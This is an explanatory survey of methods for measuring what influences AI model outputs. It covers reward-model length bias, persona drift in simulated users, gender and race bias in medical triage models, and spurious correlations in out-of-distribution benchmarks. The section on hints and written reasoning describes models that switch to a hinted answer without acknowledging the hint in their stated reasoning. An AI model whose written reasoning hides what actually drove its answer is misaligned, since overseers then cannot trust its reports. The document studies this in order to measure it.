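If a rewriting model always makes the same unwanted changes, a tester can cancel them by comparing two rewritten texts. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to study reward models, which give a chatbot's responses numerical scores. Developers use these scores to train chatbots, so it matters what raises a score. If longer responses get higher scores, length itself may raise the score, or the longer responses may be better in other ways.

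The rewriter in these experiments was GPT-4o, which nearly always corrects typos whether or not the instructions ask it to. To show why this matters, the researchers took film reviews and added typos only to those that began with a vowel. A reward model should penalise typos but not care about the first letter. One review went through these steps:

1. The original begins "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". Its score is −7.6.
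2. GPT-4o rewrites it to begin with a consonant: "Great to see some of my favorite stars". The typos are gone, and the score is −5.6.
3. GPT-4o rewrites that version to begin with a vowel again: "It was great to see some of my favorite stars". The score is still −5.6.

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer, zero. Over the whole collection, the single-rewrite estimate and the plain difference between the two groups' average scores both moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos. The double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

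Let the score be g(w) + h(e), where w is 1 if the text has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and e is everything else that a rewrite may alter. For a text that starts with the attribute, let e₀, e₁ and e₂ be the values of e in the original, the first rewrite and the second rewrite.

- Single rewrite: g(1) − g(0) + h(e₀) − h(e₁)
- Double rewrite: g(1) − g(0) + h(e₂) − h(e₁)

The effect of the attribute is g(1) − g(0). In the double-rewrite version, the last two terms cancel on average if e₁ and e₂ come from the same distribution.

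Rewriting twice removes all the error from unwanted changes only if those changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and if they add to the score independently of the attribute. The first assumption would fail if GPT-4o added new facts when lengthening a response but removed only padding when shortening it. It would also fail if the second rewrite polished the text more than the first had.

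Some attributes also don't apply to every text. After two rewrites for sentiment, a neutral question about folding clothes became one about whether they should be "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues checked samples by eye and used only datasets where the attribute was consistently meaningful.

On several leading reward models, the plain association gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. NCSOFT designed one of the models to correct an earlier model's biases, including a preference for length. RATE suggests that the improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared, and that the new model may penalise complexity. The researchers say that much of the reported "length bias" of reward models may be an artefact of the plain association.

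Nobody knows the true effects for these reward models, so the disagreement doesn't by itself show that RATE is right. In a better test, the researchers kept the reward model fixed and changed the mix of responses so that helpfulness and complexity went from uncorrelated to perfectly correlated. The association between helpfulness and the score rose steadily, but the RATE estimate stayed nearly constant, as a causal effect should. The estimate from a single rewrite was also fairly stable in this test, so the second rewrite matters most when the changes the rewriter tends to make are correlated with the attribute, as they were with the typos.

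### Moving an image in one direction

Image generators mix features too. In the CelebA portrait collection, blond hair is correlated with being female and wearing heavy makeup. Some generators edit a portrait by moving it straight towards the other side of a classifier's boundary between blond and not blond, which can change the person's gender along with the hair.

Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, try to separate such features:

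1. An existing image model, which they leave unchanged, converts the photograph into a list of numbers, z.
2. A "dictionary" supplies directions in the space of such lists, each meant to represent one property. The researchers can fit the directions to labelled properties or learn them without labels.
3. The program moves the photograph along one direction v, giving z′ = z + δv, and keeps the size of the move δ within the range found in real data.
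4. A generator turns z′ back into an image.

Older methods search for each edit by repeated small adjustments. This method calculates the edit in a single step and is up to 2,000 times faster, so a tester can try many directions.

One program edits images along directions from a public dictionary of 6,144. It was tested on a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars on railways, and it ranked the directions by how many edits both moved the image in the intended direction and changed the classifier's answer. The top directions included graffiti and rail tracks as well as features of the cars themselves. Edits to the tracks produced 40 such changes. Retraining the classifier to ignore the tracks raised its accuracy, averaged over groups defined by car type and by tracks, from 96.4% to 97.2%.

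The edited images also showed that some directions had misleading names. The one that software had named "tracks" represented a central view down a receding track, not rails anywhere in the picture. Another, named "bin", changed the body of the car. A single direction in the image model can thus combine things people consider separate, such as the rails and the camera's position. Confirming that the intended direction moved also doesn't establish that nothing else did, because the directions in this kind of dictionary overlap. Bender and colleagues note that changing one direction is not the same as changing one independent property. Their ranking is useful for finding suspicious cues, but an average effect would also have to include the photographs for which the model's answer didn't change.

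### When the model fills in the rest

Even an exact edit can change more than the tester intended, because a language model infers details that the prompt leaves out. For example, researchers who use language models to simulate people give the model a short persona, such as a 30-year-old man, show it one of two messages and compare the answers. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Intervention* that changing the message may also change the details the model infers about the man, so that the two answers come from different simulated people.

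In their example, the man talks to one of two health coaches. If the coach discusses exercise in technical terms, the model may play a serious athlete, and if the coach speaks generally, it may play someone less active. A real man would already have a certain level of fitness before he met either coach. The model starts with only the man's age and sex and infers the rest from the whole conversation, including the coach's words. If the simulated man prefers the second coach, that coach may be better, or the model may be simulating a man who is easier to please.

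Let L be the traits in the persona, X the man's full set of traits and A the message. In a randomised trial, both groups have the same distribution of traits, P(X | L). In the simulation, the distribution is P(X | A, L), which can differ between the messages. When it does, the hidden traits act as a confounder, and the observed difference is the true effect plus a bias from comparing different people. This bias arises when the model is used in place of real people. For someone studying only how the language model responds to the message, the whole difference is part of its response.

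The hidden traits can't be observed directly, so Lin and colleagues borrow a check from epidemiology called a negative control outcome. They measure something that the intervention couldn't change in a real experiment but that should shift if the hidden traits do. For example, a message about immigration can't change a person's race. If the simulated users report a different mix of races after different messages, the messages have changed who is being simulated.

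They measure the shift by the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ × the sum over all answers z of |P(z | A = 1, L) − P(z | A = 0, L)|

If a persona claims to be a Republican 60% of the time after one message and 40% after the other, and a Democrat the rest of the time, the TVD is 0.2. The TVD is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they share no answers.

In the survey experiment, each simulated user read a statement for or against making border security a priority, then said how high a priority reducing illegal immigration should be. In separate copies of the conversation, the researchers asked the user about race, citizenship, political party, ideology and other policies. In two further experiments, the user discussed a book or film with an AI agent told to be positive or negative about it. The researchers tested six models, mostly with 100 personas and 30 trials of each condition.

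The answers to the control questions shifted substantially in most cases. In the survey, answers from the small Gemma-3-4B shifted most, and those from the other models shifted by similar amounts. In the film experiment, answers from Gemma-3-4B and GPT-OSS-20B barely shifted. The researchers suggest that more capable models' answers may shift more because these models are better at inferring a consistent person from the context. The film results fit that explanation, but the survey results contradict it.

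Their remedy resembles adjustment for a confounder. They ask the simulated user about further traits after each message, pick one of the answers at random, add it to the persona for both conditions, and repeat. In the survey, this eventually reduced the shift, and the estimated effect of the statement changed over the first few rounds and then settled. For several models, though, adding region, income, education and marital status at first increased the shift, and it fell only after religion and then questions closely related to immigration were added. In the book and film experiments, the remedy worked for many models but had little effect for GPT-OSS-20B.

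Chance alone keeps the TVD above zero, so its size has to be interpreted with care. For a yes-or-no question with evenly split answers, 30 trials of each condition give an average TVD of about 0.10 even with no drift. Gemini 3 Flash had only five trials per condition, which would give about 0.25. Adding traits to a persona can also make its answers less random, which would reduce this noise and could explain part of the later decline.

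Some controls are also better than others. Reading a message can't change a person's race or citizenship, but reading a political statement might change how they rate other policies. Discussing a book may also change how a user answers when asked whether they had heard of it before. In the book experiment, the demographic controls changed little for some models, while answers about having heard of the book changed more. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the conversation itself may have caused this.

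Testers can use the same check on ordinary edits. For example, after changing the gender in a set of biographies, they could show each reader only one version of each biography and ask the reader to guess the person's age. If the guesses differ between the versions, the edit has also changed the apparent age.

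## How large must a change in the output be to count as an effect?

A change in a model's output is evidence that a feature matters only if it is larger than the change a harmless edit of the same size would cause. Yang and colleagues tested a small language model on 919 exam-style questions from the medical dataset MedQA, excluding any where the patient's gender was medically relevant. The model changed 14.9% of its answers when they swapped the gender and 14.1% when they reworded part of one sentence but left the gender alone, a difference of about seven questions. Without the second test, the first result would have looked like a serious bias.

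We can learn little about the effect of gender from the first figure alone, because a gender swap also changes the wording, and this model often changes its answer when any of the words change. A baseline edit is a harmless change used to measure this general response.

A larger model changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase. This difference was statistically significant, while the small model's was not. The evidence of a gender effect is therefore stronger for the larger model, even though it changed a smaller share of its answers.

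### Matching the paraphrase to the edit

The method works as follows:

1. Make the targeted edit, such as changing "28F" to "28M" in a patient's message, and calculate the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) that changed.
2. Have another language model paraphrase the original, changing the same share of tokens to within half a percentage point. In one 58-token message, the gender swap changed one token, so the paraphrase also changed one, turning a "somewhat" intense ache into a "fairly" intense one.
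3. Run the model under test on the original and both edited versions.
4. For each case, measure how far each edit moved the output.
5. Test whether the targeted edit moved it further on average.

A paraphrase used as a baseline should change about as much text as the edit being tested, because larger paraphrases change more answers. When Yang and colleagues reworded 5% of the tokens in a set of patient descriptions, Llama-3.1-8B changed 6% of its answers about whether the patient could manage at home. When they reworded 60%, it changed 14%. The effect of a one-word gender swap would therefore look small if it were compared with the effect of paraphrasing the whole text.

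### Shifts that change no answers

The flip rate is the share of cases in which the model's answer changes. It misses any shift in probability that leaves the same answer on top. Suppose a model's probability of answering "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85 after a gender swap, and from 0.95 to 0.94 after a paraphrase:

| | Gender swap | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changes? | No | No |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.021 | 0.0003 |
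| Change in log-odds of "yes" | −1.21 | −0.19 |

If every case looked like this, the flip rate would be zero for both edits. But if the model samples its answers from these probabilities, the swap raises the share of "no" answers from 5% to 15%.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures the distance between two sets of probabilities, P and Q. With M as their average, it is

JSD = ½ × the sum of P log₂(P/M) + ½ × the sum of Q log₂(Q/M)

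It is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. It doesn't show whether "yes" became more or less likely, so Yang and colleagues also use a regression. They code a swap to female as +1 and a swap to male as −1, and fit

change in log-odds = β × code + error

where the log-odds are the logarithm of P(yes)/P(no), and the change is the difference between the swapped version and the paraphrase. If swaps to female always lower the log-odds by 1.2 and swaps to male always raise them by 1.2, β is −1.2. If the changes go up and down equally often in both groups, β is zero, however large they are.

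The significance test for the divergence is a paired t-test. The tester subtracts each case's paraphrase divergence from its swap divergence and checks whether the average difference is above zero. If the differences across 100 cases average 0.005 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the standard error is 0.002 and the average is 2.5 standard errors above zero. If the true average were zero, a result at least that high would occur less than 1% of the time.

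The flip rate is a single number for the whole dataset, so testing the difference between the swap and paraphrase rates needs a bootstrap. The tester randomly draws cases with replacement to make a new set of the same size, keeping each case's swap and paraphrase results together, and recalculates the difference. After thousands of repetitions, the p-value is the share of draws in which the swap did not have the higher flip rate. In the MedQA experiment, the p-value was 27% for the small model and 3.8% for the larger one.

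### MedPerturb with a baseline

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reported that language models are more sensitive than clinicians to a patient's gender and style of writing. A language model wrote four altered versions of each of 100 patient descriptions. One version swapped the patient's gender, one removed it, one added hedges such as "maybe", and one added expressive words such as "wow" and "really". Four models and a group of medical students answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, whether the patient should come in, and whether the patient needed a test or other medical resource.

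They measured stability by mutual information, which is how much the answer to the original reveals about the answer to the altered version. This measure can mislead when nearly all the answers are the same. A model that answers "yes" for 99 of 100 patients and never changes an answer has a mutual information of 0.056, using natural logarithms. A clinician who answers "yes" for half the patients and changes 20% of the answers, equally in both directions, has 0.19 and appears more stable. On some questions the models gave almost all patients the same answer, which may explain part of the reported difference.

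Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison on two Llama 3.1 models, with matched paraphrases. They ran 120 tests, one for each combination of four edits, three questions, five measures and two models, and lowered the threshold for significance to about 0.004 to allow for the number of tests. Only 5 were significant, all concerning expressive language and the smaller model. These 5 came from two of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model. Neither gender edit had a significant effect on any question.

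Even the result for expressive language is a little uncertain. Some of those edits rewrote so much text that the paraphrases could not match them, which makes the excess look larger. But half of the paraphrases reached at least 97% of their target, so poor matching probably doesn't explain the whole result.

Running the same prompt repeatedly is a weaker check than paraphrasing it. Yang and colleagues also drew ten answers to each prompt and found that the edits' effects exceeded this run-to-run variation in 14 of the 24 combinations. In 12 of those 14, the edit's effect did not exceed the paraphrase's. The two checks use different statistics, which could account for some of the difference in results.

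The paraphrase test can detect a strong effect. When Yang and colleagues asked the models whether the patient was male, the gender swap changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's, while the paraphrases changed almost none.

### A gender effect that survived

The test also detected a gender effect when Yang and colleagues asked two Qwen3 models whether the subject of each of 4,472 professional biographies from Bias-in-Bios was a professor or a nurse. Changing the subject's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by 0.49 for the larger model and 0.52 for the smaller one, far more than chance would produce.

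Yet the swap changed the larger model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did. The log-odds had a standard deviation of about 15 to 20, so most biographies were far from the borderline. For a biography on the borderline, a fall of 0.49 in the log-odds would reduce the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. For one with log-odds of 15, the probability would hardly change. The bias is consistent, but it would rarely change an answer in this task.

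On a separate, smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the smaller model's excess flip rate was no longer significant, but β was still clearly negative. A tester who had only this set and measured only the flip rate would have missed the bias.

### Noise in two triage audits

*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested five models on emergency triage, where nurses rate patients from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The models rated 9,346 pairs of patient descriptions that differed only in the patient's gender and first name. The two ratings differed in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs, depending on the model.

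To measure noise, Young and Matthews ran Gemini-3-Flash twice on 500 unchanged descriptions. Two of the 499 usable pairs of ratings (0.4%) differed. They took this to confirm that the effects they observed came from the input and not from noise.

That conclusion is too strong for the four models Young and Matthews did not retest. In another condition, they removed the name, age and gender from both descriptions, which should make the two texts identical. Gemini's ratings still differed in 0.5% of pairs, DeepSeek-V3.1's in 11.9% and Nemotron-3-Super's in 63.5%. If the texts were identical, these differences can only be noise between runs, although Young and Matthews do not describe them that way. DeepSeek's flip rate after the gender swap was 12.0%, about the same as this apparent noise.

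The direction of DeepSeek's changes, however, shows that it did respond to gender:

| Change to DeepSeek-V3.1's input | Ratings that differed | Less urgent for women, relative to men |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and name swapped | 12.0% | 2.15 |
| Only gender swapped | 11.0% | 1.57 |
| Only name swapped, same gender and race | 9.9% | 1.02 |
| Name, age and gender removed from both versions | 11.9% | 1.00 |

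After the full swap, roughly 765 changes gave the woman the less urgent rating and 355 gave it to the man, whereas noise should favour neither. The baseline edit, which swaps only the name (such as Keisha to Aaliyah), changed nearly as many ratings as the gender swap, but in no particular direction. For Gemini, swapping only the gender changed 19.2% of ratings and favoured neither sex, while swapping only the name changed 18.5%.

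In September 2026, some of the MedPerturb researchers put the same three questions to five models and ten physicians, using a larger set of cases (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, *Sense and Sensitivity*). They compared the models' responses to the edits with the physicians' responses to the same edits, rather than with the models' responses to a paraphrase.

The researchers kept only the cases where the physicians' majority answer was the same before and after the edit. On these, accuracy fell by 14.2 points for DeepSeek-R1-32B, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B and 1.3 to 3.6 for the other three models. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points. This way of choosing cases partly explains the physicians' stability, but it is harder to explain the models' losses that way.

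Those losses may have little to do with gender, though. Over all the cases, DeepSeek-R1-32B was 82.8% accurate in judging whether the patient should come in. Its accuracy was 59.6% with gender swapped, 59.5% with gender removed, 61.8% with expressive language added and 59.0% with hedges added. The last two figures come from a narrower set of cases, but getting similar results from such different edits suggests that the model was responding to rewritten text in general. A paraphrase baseline would test this directly.

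All three groups found that edits which should be irrelevant change triage answers, but their findings on gender differ. Young and Matthews found a clear bias against women in DeepSeek-V3.1 and a weaker one in Gemini. Yang and colleagues found no gender effect beyond the baseline in the Llama models. Gourabathina and colleagues compared accuracy for patients who were originally female and originally male, and most of the differences were not significant. The main exception was MedGemma, which was less accurate about whether the originally female patients should come in. This was also true after the swap, when the text described them as male, so the cause was probably something in those cases other than the stated gender.

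The groups tested different models, and sample size also matters. Among the 100 descriptions that Yang and colleagues used, a bias like DeepSeek-V3.1's would change about 12 ratings, split roughly 8 to 4, which is too few to distinguish from an even split.

### What a null result leaves open

A paraphrase can change the meaning, especially in medicine, where a slightly different word may suggest a different severity. Yang and colleagues note that this makes their test conservative, since the targeted edit then has to exceed a real effect as well as noise. They also tried a baseline that keeps the original words and adds a sentence saying that a family member came to the appointment. The gender edits did not have a larger effect than this baseline either, so their null result for gender in MedPerturb doesn't depend on the quality of the paraphrases.

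More seriously, most of these tests compare the size of the changes and ignore their direction. DiscrimEval is a set of yes-or-no decisions about people described by age, race and gender. Yang and colleagues reanalyzed it and found that changing the person from white to Black raised Llama-3.1-70B's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average. But none of the 14 demographic changes they tried significantly exceeded the paraphrase baseline.

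But the DiscrimEval result does not rule out a consistent bias. Suppose that the change of race raised the log-odds by 1 in every scenario, while the paraphrases raised them by 1 in half of the scenarios and lowered them by 1 in the rest. The test would find no excess because the changes would be about equally large, yet only the change of race would consistently favour one group. To detect such a bias, a tester would need to compare the average signed changes.

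Harmless edits can also push the output in one direction, so a consistent direction is not enough to establish an effect. When Yang and colleagues repeated an older test of racial bias in pain treatment on GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, paraphrasing significantly shifted the average probability of refusing treatment in all 28 comparisons, while changing the demographics did so in 13. A consistent shift after a demographic edit therefore still needs to be compared with the shifts that harmless edits produce, including their direction.

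An input may also have an effect even when the change in output does not clearly exceed the baseline. In the MedQA experiment, the small model's excess was 0.8 points, and its p-value implies a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the true excess could plausibly be anywhere from −1.8 to 3.4 points. To show that an effect is negligible, a tester has to choose a limit in advance, such as 1 point, and collect enough cases to rule out anything larger.

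A model can still be unsafe to use after a null result. If 14% of its diagnoses change when somebody rewords part of a sentence, the model is unreliable for both men and women.

### Hints and written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer, and they often test it by inserting a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes one such test. The tester records the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then adds a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours a different option. If the model switches to that option without mentioning the professor in its reasoning, the tester counts the reasoning as unfaithful.

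This assumes that the hint caused the switch. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave six kinds of hint to 12 openly available models on 498 questions. When a hint appeared to change an answer, the models acknowledged it 39.7% to 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. The 41,832 runs equal one run without a hint and one with each kind of hint for every model and question. That leaves no runs with a harmless insertion, so the data can't show how many of the 10,276 affected answers would have changed anyway.

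Suppose a hint moves 20% of answers to the hinted option, and a neutral sentence of the same length moves 3% to that option. Roughly 3 in 20 of the switches would have happened without the hint, so a model that mentioned the hint every time it relied on it would score 85%, not 100%. With a weaker hint that moved only 5% of answers, the same model would score 40%. A model could therefore look less faithful just because the hint was less persuasive.

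A single run also gives little information about how a hint affects the probability of each answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) notes that hints can shift the distribution of answers even when the reasoning never mentions them. It recommends resampling the reasoning from different points to find where the shift occurs.

Zaman and Srivastava drew 128 samples per question. The chance that one small model, Gemma-3-4B, mentioned the professor at least once in 16 runs where it switched its answer was close to 90%. They take this as a sign that much of the reasoning was incomplete rather than unfaithful. But if every such run had the same chance of a mention, about 13% would be enough to produce that figure, so someone who read one run would usually find no mention. For hints hidden in metadata, more samples made little difference.

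They also found that reasoning that omits the hint can still affect the answer. Replacing such reasoning with an ellipsis changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many of their settings. The hint's absence from the written reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning didn't affect the answer.

A better test would run each question many times unchanged, with a neutral sentence added, and with the hint added. The hint's effect is how much more often the model gives the hinted answer with the hint than with the neutral sentence. This estimates how many switches to the hinted answer the hint caused, but not which ones, so a tester still can't label the reasoning in any single run unfaithful just because it omits the hint.

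## Do tests on data from new sources reveal reliance on spurious correlations?

A tester can also collect new inputs from a place where the suspected correlation no longer holds, instead of editing existing ones. A model that identifies animals by their background should fail on photos from a farm where camels graze on grass. Here, "new data" means data from a different source or setting than the training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution data, and "familiar data" means data from the same source as the training data. Testing on new data avoids edits that change too much, and the tester doesn't have to guess in advance which cue the model uses.

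Tests on data from new sources sometimes expose a shortcut. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used collection of fake and genuine news, compared a pretrained language model with a linear model that uses only which words occur. When the articles were split at random into training and test sets, the language model ranked the test articles almost perfectly and beat the linear model. On articles from unseen sources, its average precision, a measure of ranking quality, fell 2.5 times as much as the linear model's, which made it the worse choice for such sources. No publisher in the collection had both true and false articles, so the training data gave no way to separate a publisher's style from the truth of its stories.

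In a simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a spurious feature was positively correlated with the outcome in the training data but negatively correlated with it in the test data. The squared error was about 18 times higher in the test than in training, and adding more training data of the same kind did not narrow the gap.

### Accuracy on the line

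On many standard benchmarks, however, the models that do best on familiar data also do best on new data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found this for variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for satellite images and for photographs of wildlife. The pattern held across network designs, training settings, amounts of data and lengths of training. Models usually score lower on the new data, but on a graph of new accuracy against familiar accuracy, with one point per model, the points lie close to a rising line. The graph's axes stretch out differences near 0% and 100%, so the distance from 84% to 98% is about the same as the distance from 50% to 84%.

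This is puzzling if models gain accuracy by relying on spurious correlations. The models that rely on them most should do best on familiar data and worst on new data, so the line relating accuracy on new data to accuracy on familiar data should slope downward.

Researchers have designed many methods to make models ignore unstable cues. Wang, Wu and Zhang note in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains* that these methods do about as well as ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the training examples, when tested on DomainBed, a suite of datasets built for this purpose. An optimistic explanation is that spurious correlations rarely do much harm in practice.

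### Benchmarks that leave the correlation in place

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues instead that most of these benchmarks never change the spurious correlation enough to hurt a model that uses it. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. If a second hospital also X-rays most of its patients after inserting the tube, the model will do well there too, so the test can't reveal that it relies on the tubes.

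To expose reliance on spurious features, the new data must satisfy

accuracy of f_core on new data > accuracy of f_all on new data

where f_all is the best model for the familiar data using every feature, and f_core is the best one using only features whose link with the label does not change. A benchmark that fails this condition is misspecified for the purpose. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives the condition in terms of the data. The spurious correlation must reverse, or its signal must become weak enough relative to the noise.

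A small example shows how weak it has to be. Suppose a model extracts two scores from each photograph, one for the animal and one for the background. The animal score averages +1 for cows and −1 for camels. The background score averages +r for cows and −r for camels. Both have independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The model multiplies the background score by a weight w, adds the animal score, and answers "cow" if the total is positive. Its accuracy is

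Φ((1 + wr) / √(1 + w²))

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution below t. In training, r = 1, so the cues are equally informative and the best weight is w = 1. A model that ignores the background has w = 0.

| Photographs whose background score points to the right animal | Accuracy using both cues | Accuracy using the animal only |
|---|---|---|
| 84% (training, r = 1) | 92.1% | 84.1% |
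| 69% (r = 0.5) | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| 60% (r = 0.25) | 81.2% | 84.1% |
| 50% (r = 0) | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| 16% (r = −1) | 50.0% | 84.1% |

The ranking changes when r falls below √2 − 1 (about 0.41), where the background indicates the correct label for 66% of photographs. The ranking can therefore change without the correlation reversing, but halving r is not enough to change it.

Many benchmarks change something other than a spurious correlation. *OoD Bench* (2022) distinguishes diversity shift from correlation shift. In PACS, one of the DomainBed datasets, models typically train on photographs, paintings and cartoons and then classify sketches. This is a hard test of whether a model can handle an unfamiliar style, but it doesn't necessarily reverse the correlation between any cue the model learned and the label.

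### Which datasets pass?

Salaudeen and Chiou's group found that most of the leading datasets they audited show accuracy on the line, which they take as a sign that the datasets are misspecified. They recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change correlations.

Colored MNIST is built so that testing on a new group of data reveals reliance on a spurious correlation. Its makers coloured handwritten digits red or green so that colour predicts the label, then reversed the correlation in one group. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods scored well in the groups where the correlation was +90% or +80%, and poorly where it was −90%.

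Teney, Lin and colleagues, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that on several other datasets, models that did better on data like their training data tended to do worse on data from a different distribution. One of these datasets was Waterbirds, which pairs two kinds of bird with two kinds of background and reverses the pairing in the test. In another, models classify research abstracts by subject and are tested on abstracts from a different period.

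Teney and colleagues also found a trade-off between accuracy on familiar and new sources in Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from different hospitals in which models look for tumours. They took ten pretrained networks and retrained the last layer of each many times, for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, longer training raised accuracy on the familiar hospitals slightly and lowered it on the new one. This pattern disappeared when they plotted all ten networks together using only the versions trained for ten passes. Earlier studies may have missed such patterns because they compared too narrow a range of models.

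Even when a test reverses the correlation, the choice of models can also produce a rising line. Suppose two models both give the background a weight of 1, but one detects the animal better, so that its animal score averages ±1.5 instead of ±1. They score 96.1% and 92.1% on familiar data, and 63.8% and 50.0% with the background reversed. The better model stays ahead, although both rely heavily on the background. A rising line is therefore a reason to doubt a benchmark, but it doesn't prove that the spurious correlation still holds in the new data, so the size of the fall in accuracy matters too.

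*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) supports this caution. The researchers trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which they had artificially linked the region of the world to the label, then tested them on images without that link. Networks that were more accurate on images like those used in training still tended to be more accurate on the new images. This relationship reversed only when the researchers also corrupted many of the training labels and trained the networks until they had memorised every label. To memorise a wrong label, a network has to use irrelevant details of the image, and those may change in new data. When the researchers stopped the training earlier, the relationship remained positive even with the corrupted labels, though less clearly.

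### Searching for the examples where better models do worse

A benchmark can also contain the harmful shift in only some of its examples. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, search for such examples with a method called OODSelect:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the familiar data, and measure each one's accuracy on familiar test examples.
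2. Record which of the new examples each model classifies correctly.
3. Choose a subset size S, and give every new example j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1.
4. Adjust the weights to minimise: correlation(familiar accuracy, accuracy on the weighted examples) + λ(S − sum of the weights)². The second term keeps the subset close to the chosen size.
5. Measure the correlation again on models that played no part in the selection.

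In Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, the correlation over all the new data was 0.89. On 1,000 selected photographs it was −0.77. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, it was 0.86 overall and −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. The largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower were:

| Dataset | New examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
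| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments (toxic online comments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (everyday objects) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

One worry is that anyone who searches for a subset of the data that reverses the ranking of two models will find one. Suppose model A gets 800 of 1,000 examples right and model B gets 700. Both models get 600 right, only A gets another 200 right, only B gets another 100 right, and neither gets the remaining 100 right. Dropping the 200 that only A gets right leaves 800 examples, on which B scores 87.5% and A scores 75%. B's lead on this subset may be due only to luck, even though the subset covers 80% of the data.

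Using separate models in the last step guards well against luck of this kind, because a chance disagreement between A and B would not recur in hundreds of other models. Salaudeen and Zhang's group also selected examples with some families of network and checked them with others, and the negative correlation weakened but did not disappear. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the method was not simply picking hard examples.

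These checks show that the reversal is a real pattern in how models trained on the familiar data respond to those examples, but not that a spurious correlation causes it. Wrongly labelled examples could also contribute, since in a task with two possible labels a better model will disagree with a wrong label more often. The near-zero correlation for the hardest examples counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out for every subset.

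The sizes in the table can overstate how many examples produce the reversal. An example that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, has almost no influence on the correlation, so the search can include many of these without undoing the reversal. The 77% for chest X-rays therefore doesn't mean that better models do worse on 77% of patients.

It is also hard to say what the selected examples have in common. Among the X-rays, one category of pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, made up 68% of the subset, compared with 61% of all the new data. The subset also had a different mix of sexes and races. For the everyday photographs, language and vision models generated descriptions such as "motion blur" and "extreme close-ups", but Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues did not find these consistent or robust.

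By contrast, among vision-language models not trained on the task, those that did better on the familiar data generally did better on the selected subsets too, with correlations of at least 0.62. The researchers warn against taking this as robustness, because both sets of images may have been equally new to these models, or equally familiar if the public datasets were in their training data. A subset that reveals one kind of model's reliance on spurious correlations may not reveal another's. For example, the backgrounds that mislead CLIP, which learned from captioned web images, can differ from those that mislead ImageNet models.

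Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues argue that a cue can be spurious even if it helps on the new data as a whole, because average performance can hide harm to particular patients, and because a link produced by historical bias, such as the one between occupation and gender, may persist in every dataset anyone collects.

### Setting the correlation by design

The makers of a test can avoid searching for a changed correlation by building one in. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), in *Spawrious*, used an image generator to make about 152,000 pictures of four breeds of dog against six backgrounds, and used a captioning program to remove pictures without a recognisable dog. In one of the hardest versions, the pairings were:

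| Breed | Main background in training | Background in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Jungle | Mountain |
| Dachshund | Mountain | Snow |
| Labrador | Snow | Desert |
| Corgi | Desert | Jungle |

In one part of the training data, 97% of each breed's pictures show that breed's main background. In another part, 87% do. The rest show a beach. A training method can use this difference as a hint that the background is unreliable. In the test, each breed appears against a background that accompanied a different breed in training. A model that used only the background would get every test picture wrong, while random guessing would get 25% right.

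After ordinary training, a ResNet18 network scored 65.7%, so it must have used the dogs' appearance to a large extent. It scored 47.0% on another hard version, in which two breeds exchange a pair of backgrounds with the other two.

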